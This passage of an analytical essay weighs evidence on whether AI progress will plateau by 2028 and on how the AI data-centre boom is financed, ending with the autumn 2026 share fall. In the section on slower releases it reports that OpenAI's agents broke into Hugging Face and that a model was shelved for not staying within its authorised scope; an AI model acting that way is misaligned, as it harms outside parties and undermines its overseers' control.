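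Ord argues that RL seemed cheap only because developers started with so little of it. When RL costs 1% as much as initial training, increasing it tenfold barely changes the total cost. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in October 2025, Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other developers were not far behind. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted only "a bit of slowdown this year" for 2026 and saw room for about two more tenfold increases in RL.

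Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models reason for longer, but disputes Ord's numbers. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its charts, so the slope can be estimated from only a few points. In smaller experiments by other researchers, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope for o1 would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100.

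Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. The estimate may overstate the decline, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and the small models do better on benchmarks than in practice.

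Cheaper access to existing abilities does not by itself produce new ones, so Ord could still be right about the frontier. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asks whether agents complete longer tasks only because developers spend more on each one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that longer tasks naturally cost more, as they do with human workers. Redwood Research found that for the longest tasks each frontier model could do half of the time, the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one model to the next. The length of those tasks also kept doubling about every three months when spending per task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. These findings are strong evidence against rising spending as the explanation for the trend, at least for software.

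If the argument about checking is right, by 2028 models will be excellent at mathematics and programming but hardly better than today at work that takes human judgement to assess. The argument's weakest premise is that skills do not carry over, since Cheng and colleagues found that they sometimes do. Developers could also train models to judge other models' work, but Bengio and colleagues describe this as largely theoretical where no correct answers are available.

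### A missing ingredient

Some critics think the problem is the models' basic design, or architecture. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The critics argue that transformers lack something needed for human-level work, that making them larger will not provide it, and that nobody has a replacement ready.

People who expect capabilities to stall disagree about what current systems lack. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models trained mainly on text lack an adequate model of the physical world, and that their errors compound over long outputs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Another candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience after training. A human employee improves over months in a job, while a model's parameters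 normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI systems still cannot robustly learn new skills or form memories.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues bear on LeCun's point about errors. When they inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its own earlier work, the model then made more mistakes, so errors did more than accumulate at a constant rate. Larger models had the same weakness. Models trained to reason before answering were largely free of it, which suggests that it is not a flaw in the architecture. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in a single turn without such reasoning, whereas its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

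Reasoning models are still transformers, so a flaw that survives scaling need not be architectural. Models also became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. Critics who called either weakness a permanent limit would have been wrong, although continual learning may prove harder to fix.

Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Milmo, warns instead that progress could stall because of an obstacle that researchers do not foresee and cannot quickly solve. Nobody can test that claim in advance or derive a particular prediction for 2028 from it. But it is a good reason not to rule out a stall just because each known problem seems to have a solution.

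The more specific argument does lead to the prediction that if continual learning is missing and scaling cannot supply it, an agent in 2028 that has done a job for six months will be no better at it than on its first day, apart from what it can look up in its notes. Thousands of researchers are looking for a fix or a good enough substitute, so the argument's weakest premise is that nobody will find one.

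This argument supports a temporary stall more clearly than a permanent one. In the essay for Forethought, Ord notes that people become intelligent without reading the whole internet, so more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If someone discovered one after developers had built enormous data centres, capabilities could jump.

### AI research done by AI

All five arguments could fail if AI systems take over AI research. Better models would find better algorithms, which would produce still better models, removing the bottlenecks faster than human researchers could.

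Automated research would help most where the obstacle is a lack of ideas, such as how to learn more from limited text or how to check work that has no single right answer. It would help less with power stations and chip factories, which take years to build whoever designs them. More efficient algorithms could partly make up for that delay. If automated research raised the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to thirtyfold while compute still grew fivefold a year, the loss would halve in less than three years instead of five. Returns would still diminish, though, unless the faster research also changed the exponent.

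The process also has to sustain itself. Each discovery makes AI better at research, but the remaining discoveries may be harder. If the difficulty grows faster than AI's research ability, progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. CFG reports that developers use models to write tests, generate training data and suggest changes to model designs. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a benchmark of AI research engineering on which agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often at eight-hour ones. This weakness at longer tasks has probably shrunk since, because the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly.

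The stronger objection is that research involves more than completing tasks. Researchers have to choose between vague goals, and they often wait a long time to learn whether an idea works. Their experiments also need compute, and AI companies already spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. A shortage of chips would therefore slow down even very capable automated researchers.

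In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so even then they thought such an acceleration was unlikely.

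## How to recognise a plateau, and how earlier claims fared

Commentators have announced an AI plateau several times since 2024, and each time the main measures of capability kept rising. The next announcement could still be right, but it would be hard to check, because test scores can flatten while models are still improving, and companies can make progress on unreleased models when public ones are no longer getting better.

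### When a test runs out

Benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%, even if models keep improving. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even a much better model could now gain at most 2.4 points.

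Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Only stagnation could be evidence of a capability plateau. Their index compares the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ with the statistical uncertainty of that gap, SE:

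*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high.

That count depends heavily on one adjustment. The index treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that very large tests don't dominate. On a 400-question test with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 88%, the index is 0.84 with this adjustment and 0.03 without it. Dropping the adjustment barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Five models tied at 30% would also get an index of 1, so the index alone cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

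Faulty questions can also make scores level off while models are still improving. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

When scores on a test saturate, developers switch to other tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit the older MMLU and MATH-500, and that frontier developers now favour harder tests such as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Scores start low again on each new test. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July and 62.7% in September. The September figure is from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also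 reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it ran with software features designed by OpenAI. Since the same model's score can differ by 37 points depending on how it is run, there is good reason to distrust small changes in any single score.

Models can run out of benchmark questions, but not open research problems. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If the claim survives scrutiny, it is hard to reconcile with a plateau in AI's mathematical ability. A year without such a result would be much weaker evidence for a plateau, because nobody knows how hard the next open problem is.

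### The limits of the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR has too few long tasks to measure high values reliably. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and can place the 50% point accurately only if the model fails enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite". On that suite, a plateau at 20 hours would have been hard to distinguish from continued doubling.

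The error could also exaggerate recent progress. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about task lengths could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a range of zero to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% cut would set the trend back by about two months and a 60% cut by about five, so neither would turn growth into a plateau.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly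 up to 30 minutes and more slowly after that, which an observer could mistake for a plateau. The horizon actually kept growing at least as fast beyond 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Capabilities had therefore not plateaued beyond the 16-hour limit, at least on tasks that a program can check.

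The models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure performance at one point in time, so METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out whether AI has stopped improving at such work.

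### Slower releases without a technical limit

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a hard case. In August it said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

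OpenAI's public flagship models showed no progress for about two months. OpenAI had chosen to slow down, so this was not a plateau, but the choice was partly forced because it could not make the newer model behave well enough. If that problem kept recurring, users would experience a plateau even while unreleased models became more capable.

This gap was short. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but the reception was mostly negative. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. User disappointment is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. Mowshowitz also reports that the leading models tied at 62 on one independent index at comparable settings,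 which could simply mean that rivals had caught up with one another.

Evidence from inside the companies would help, but outsiders can rarely check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. He argues that this acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could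 help others go faster.

Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes another indicator, suggested by OpenAI, which is the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies could publish it without releasing a model, and it would not saturate as an exam does. But it covers only initial training, and lower perplexity does not reliably mean greater ability.

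### Three announcements of a plateau

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest large training runs had brought smaller gains than developers had hoped. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* (2024) relied largely on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's next model, Orion, who considered it a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5 and then discontinued it, so the reports were reasonably accurate about initial training.

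The first reports that scaling was hitting limits were a poor guide to capability, because reasoning models supplied the next gains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so progress remains visible when developers change tests. Its best score rose from about 142 with o1 in December 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Two years after the first reports, a Stanford study again concluded that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). That conclusion, too, could be true of one method while other methods continue to improve capabilities.

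GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they had expected a larger jump. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. The long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, would have raised the horizon from o3's level to about 2 hours 13 minutes by the day GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 was almost exactly on that trend, though below the faster one that some researchers already suspected.

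One commenter took GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress that projected a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025. A model first reached four hours in early 2026. The sceptics were right that the fastest forecast would miss its date, but anyone who inferred a plateau was wrong.

The third claim had the most explicit mathematics. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data:

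*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, *K* its ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the turning point. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026, and their best fit put *t*₀ eight months earlier, at 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best horizons around that date were 92 to 110 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon had a lower bound of five hours. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but that probably explains little of the difference.

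Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and they have a point there. Long before the turning point, *h* is roughly *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), so doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. METR gives much the same reason for distrusting early S-curve fits, but that reasoning also means that a straight line on METR's chart cannot rule out a ceiling just ahead.

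Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. Progress can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the previous one levels off. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base models, the same month as the press reports, and June 2026 for reasoning. The June 2026 date implied a marked slowdown in late 2026, but METR's November results do not show one.

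### Progress on real work

The best contrary evidence comes from the developers themselves. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's internal data as showing flat progress on real research tasks that year. If he is right, benchmark gains were not carrying over to the work that matters most for further progress.

Newer data make it hard to argue that capabilities are flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. The company warns that its staff may have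 changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller.

Naam's later argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is stronger. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. By his estimates, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Benchmarks therefore seem to overstate what agents can do in ordinary research, and perhaps how fast they are improving, but OpenAI's figure was still rising.

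### What forecasters expect

Forecasters mostly give dates for AGI, so readers have to infer the probability of slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

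A late predicted date does not imply a plateau, because AI could improve every year and still fail in one occupation that is hard to automate. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Observations that would count as a plateau

No single measure is enough. The starting point would be two years without gains on benchmarks that still have plenty of valid unsolved questions, despite undiminished effort by several developers and with no long pause or legal limit to explain it. A convincing case would also need the following to hold over that period, and by December 2026 the evidence for most of these conditions pointed the other way:

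- The time horizon stays within its margin of error on a suite with enough long tasks. Two years of doubling every four months would multiply it by 64, so even an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide growth at that pace.
- Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models find no gains there either.
- Success on a fixed set of real work tasks stays flat, including tasks that need judgement.

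## How the AI boom is financed and what could end it

Even if AI models keep improving, the companies that build them could run out of money. They spend far more on data centres than they currently earn from AI, and in 2026 the largest of them began to rely on outside funding to cover the difference.

### Where the money comes from

People and businesses pay model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers spend much of this on computing power, which they rent from large cloud companies or from "neoclouds", smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. The cloud companies and neoclouds pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Chip makers get their money before anyone knows whether the chips will earn back their cost. Nvidia, the largest, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres,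 as Wang and Chen report in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026).

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. It puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion.

Until recently, profits from advertising, software and online shopping covered this spending. In the first nine months of 2026, however, the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Capex had not exceeded operating cash since 2011. The five companies also cut share buybacks by 83%, which freed $68 billion.

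Bonds supply much of the rest. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, in those nine months. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion more by borrowing and selling shares, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). It expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and expects to pay for its own growth from 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Until then, it needs investors to lend it money or buy its shares.

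Other commitments do not yet count as debt. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not started. A company normally records a lease as a liability only when it begins. Meta shares ownership of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. According to Fitzgerald, it will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost and rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners must provide the other $33 billion or so. Meta borrows less this way, but it will owe rent for as long as the leases run, whether or not AI pays off.

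Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds, are a natural source of money for AI projects. Their loans rarely trade, so a borrower's problems can stay hidden until it misses a payment.

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no user has paid anything. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, which all sell chips or computing power, took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in November. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Meta has announced plans to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

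Such deals can be sound. The supplier receives shares that may gain value, and Anthropic has many paying customers. But a loss of confidence hurts both sides at once. If chip sales fall, chip makers have less to invest in their customers, who then have less to spend on chips.

### A break-even calculation

Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

AI revenue ≥ capex/*L* + operating costs + *rK*

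Here *L* is the useful life of the equipment in years, *K* the capital invested, and *r* the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. If operating costs take a fixed share of revenue and leave a margin *m* before depreciation, the condition becomes:

AI revenue ≥ (capex/*L* + *rK*)/*m*

Capex of $725 billion, near the lower end of the four companies' plans for 2026, would cost $145 billion a year if written off over five years. At a 50% margin, the companies would need $290 billion of revenue a year for five years to recover that one year's spending, not counting the required return.

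Reported AI revenue is well below that. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to an unnamed source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two figures add up to $118 billion, about 40% of the requirement. The owners of the data centres receive only part of this. Anthropic, for example, spent roughly $5 billion on infrastructure and computing in the third quarter, or 30% of its revenue. But the total leaves out smaller developers and whatever revenue AI adds to the cloud companies' own products.

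Growth in cloud sales is a more direct measure of what the builders earn. Sales at Microsoft's cloud platform Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Sales at Amazon's cloud division rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua. Annualized, the two increases total about $95 billion. That total includes some growth unrelated to AI, and it leaves out Google's cloud division, where sales more than doubled.

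The required revenue depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts and on the margin:

| Useful life | 40% margin | 50% margin | 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $604 billion | $483 billion | $403 billion |
| 5 years | $363 billion | $290 billion | $242 billion |
| 6 years | $302 billion | $242 billion | $201 billion |

Using a single lifetime for all assets is a simplification, because buildings outlast chips. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical capex on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years, and 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all four companies had this mix and the data centres lasted 20 years, the requirement would fall to $182 billion. If the servers then lasted three years instead of six, it would be $340 billion. Microsoft's mix is less favourable. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports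 that short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of its capex in the third quarter, up from 50% a year earlier.

The capex also includes non-AI spending. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's third-quarter capex. If AI's share were three-quarters across the four companies, the basic requirement would drop from $290 billion to about $218 billion.

Two other corrections raise the figure. Investors want a return as well as their money back, and at 8% a year this adds $58 billion in the first year, which lifts the requirement from $290 billion to $406 billion. The companies also keep spending. In early November, analysts' average forecast for their 2027 capex was $1.04 trillion, according to a Jefferies note summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). On the basic assumptions, that would require another $416 billion a year.

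Revenue could catch up quickly, however. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times what it was a year earlier, and it rose 47% in the third quarter. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, three or four more quarters of such growth at Anthropic would bring the two companies' combined revenue to $290 billion. Growth at that pace rarely lasts, but the present gap does not prove that investors will lose money.

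### Whether it is a bubble

Economists call an asset a bubble when its price exceeds what its expected future cash flows justify. Investors will pay the excess only if they expect to sell at a still higher price. In the simplest model that Wang and Chen describe, the excess has to grow as fast as the return investors require, so at 10% a year it doubles in about seven years. Nobody can observe the justified price directly, so it is hard to settle whether an asset is in a bubble.

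The investor Ruchir Sharma looks for four signs of a bubble: overinvestment, overvaluation, overly wide ownership and too much debt. He argued in late 2025 that AI showed all four and that higher interest rates would end the boom. His point about debt became stronger in 2026, when capital spending overtook operating cash flow. Overvaluation became harder to argue because, by 1 December, the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, stood at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). If earnings fall short of those expectations, stocks are more expensive than that ratio suggests.

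Wang and Chen add that AI chip makers depend on a few customers, who may order more than they need during a shortage and cancel later. Demand could also weaken because employers struggle to turn AI trials into profit.

The best argument against a bubble is that users are already paying large and rapidly growing amounts. Computing capacity is also scarce. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast in the third quarter because some suppliers delivered capacity late. Oracle has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, but it may not collect all of it because some of its customers, including OpenAI, need to raise money themselves.

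Earnings growth can overstate how well the investment is paying off. Seven large US technology companies increased their combined profit by 20.8% in the third quarter, to $141.6 billion, according to LaC News24. But a company that spends $100 billion on equipment with a five-year life deducts only $20 billion a year from its profit, so profits can stay high for a while even if the investment is a mistake. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, reflects the full cost immediately. For the four largest builders, it fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the 12 months to September.

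Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They consider chip makers and large cloud companies better supported than private model developers, makers of simple AI applications and speculative data centres. Judging these groups separately is sensible, but the ranking is a judgement based on existing literature. They propose several statistical tests for bubbles but do not run any of them.

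### What could end the boom

Higher interest rates are the broadest threat, because they raise the return every project must earn. At a 50% margin, each extra percentage point on $725 billion requires another $14.5 billion of revenue in the first year. On 2 December, ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates the following week, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq*. The large cloud companies can probably bear an extra point or two because their other businesses are profitable, but neoclouds have no other profitable businesses to rely on.

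A failed refinancing could bring down a neocloud even if its data centres were full. Neoclouds may have to repay loans before their chips have earned enough to cover them, so they borrow again. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% on 25 November, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Investors would demand roughly the same rate on similar new debt. At 18% interest, chips that last five years must bring in 76 cents of revenue in the first year for every dollar spent on them, compared with 52 cents at 6%. Trouble would also spread to stronger companies such as Microsoft, which rents some of its capacity from neoclouds.

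Weak demand is harder to detect early. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. None of the 180 US technology executives surveyed between May and July for PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% of the companies expected to raise them. But the survey predates the OpenAI report and covered only companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Demand could also fail in the older businesses that pay for AI construction. Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and its managers concede that AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

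Falling prices could cause a bust even while usage grows. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result. If a developer halves its price, usage must double to keep revenue level, which takes more computing unless the models also become cheaper to run. Models often do become cheaper to run, and Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of Muse, its AI app, more than tenfold within a year. But rivals can use similar gains to cut their own prices, leaving users better off and data centre owners short of revenue.

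Local opposition to data centres limits supply instead of demand. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026). Pauses would hurt chip makers and builders with half-finished sites and loans to repay. Owners of completed data centres might gain, because scarcity would let them charge more. Limits could also make a later bust less likely by preventing overbuilding.

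### The share fall of autumn 2026

Several of these threats came together in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October, and selling began soon afterwards. On 29 October, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value after its quarterly results, even though its cloud business was booming. On 5 November, after the Democrats' gains in the midterms, the Nasdaq-100 index of large companies fell 6.4% as investors feared that the new Congress would slow the building of data centres.

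Nvidia's shares soared on 23 November after Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, unexpectedly returned, but they fell sharply two days later. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG calls the return "a sideshow to the real issue". He blamed higher interest rates, which were undermining confidence in the way companies finance AI.

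On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record close, and the main index of US chip shares was over 43% below its peak. Reports of the losses differ partly because chip shares peaked in June and the Nasdaq in October. Prices had partly recovered by 1 December. Nvidia's shares, which had nearly halved, were then about 34% below their record, and the S&P 500 was only 5.3% below its own, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*.

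The recovery soon faltered. On 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.36% after reports that Nvidia would delay its quarterly filing and that OpenAI was missing its targets (Reuters, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, The Straits Times, 2026). The S&P 500 closed about 7% below its October record.

During this turmoil, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. In early October, prospective buyers had thought the company might be worth $2 trillion, but after 5 November they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. Anthropic nevertheless sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70–78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, and the private sale brought the total to $107.3 billion.

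Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November. That valued the company at $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares that employees are due to receive, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Even at the offer price, the diluted value was about 22 times annualised revenue. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November but had recovered to $110.76 by 1 December. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, because early shareholders will gradually become free to sell.

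The AI sector has not lost access to money, since Anthropic was able to raise $107 billion during a sell-off. But up to a quarter of that came from suppliers of chips and computing power, and investors may be less willing to fund weaker companies.

The losses only loosely matched Wang and Chen's ranking. CoreWeave and other heavy borrowers suffered badly, as the ranking would suggest, but so did Nvidia and Broadcom, which make large profits. Anthropic, which is in a group Wang and Chen consider riskier, was trading a third above its offer price on 1 December. Share prices alone cannot show who was right about the bubble, since higher interest rates can lower the value of a sound company too.

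### Whether capability doubts or funding cuts were involved

Doubts about capability seem to have played little part in the fall. Reports mention debt, interest rates, inflation, tariffs, the elections and Nvidia's troubles. The closest to a doubt about capability is in an Associated Press story in Newsday, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), which describes worries over whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. An investor could have such worries without expecting models to stop improving.

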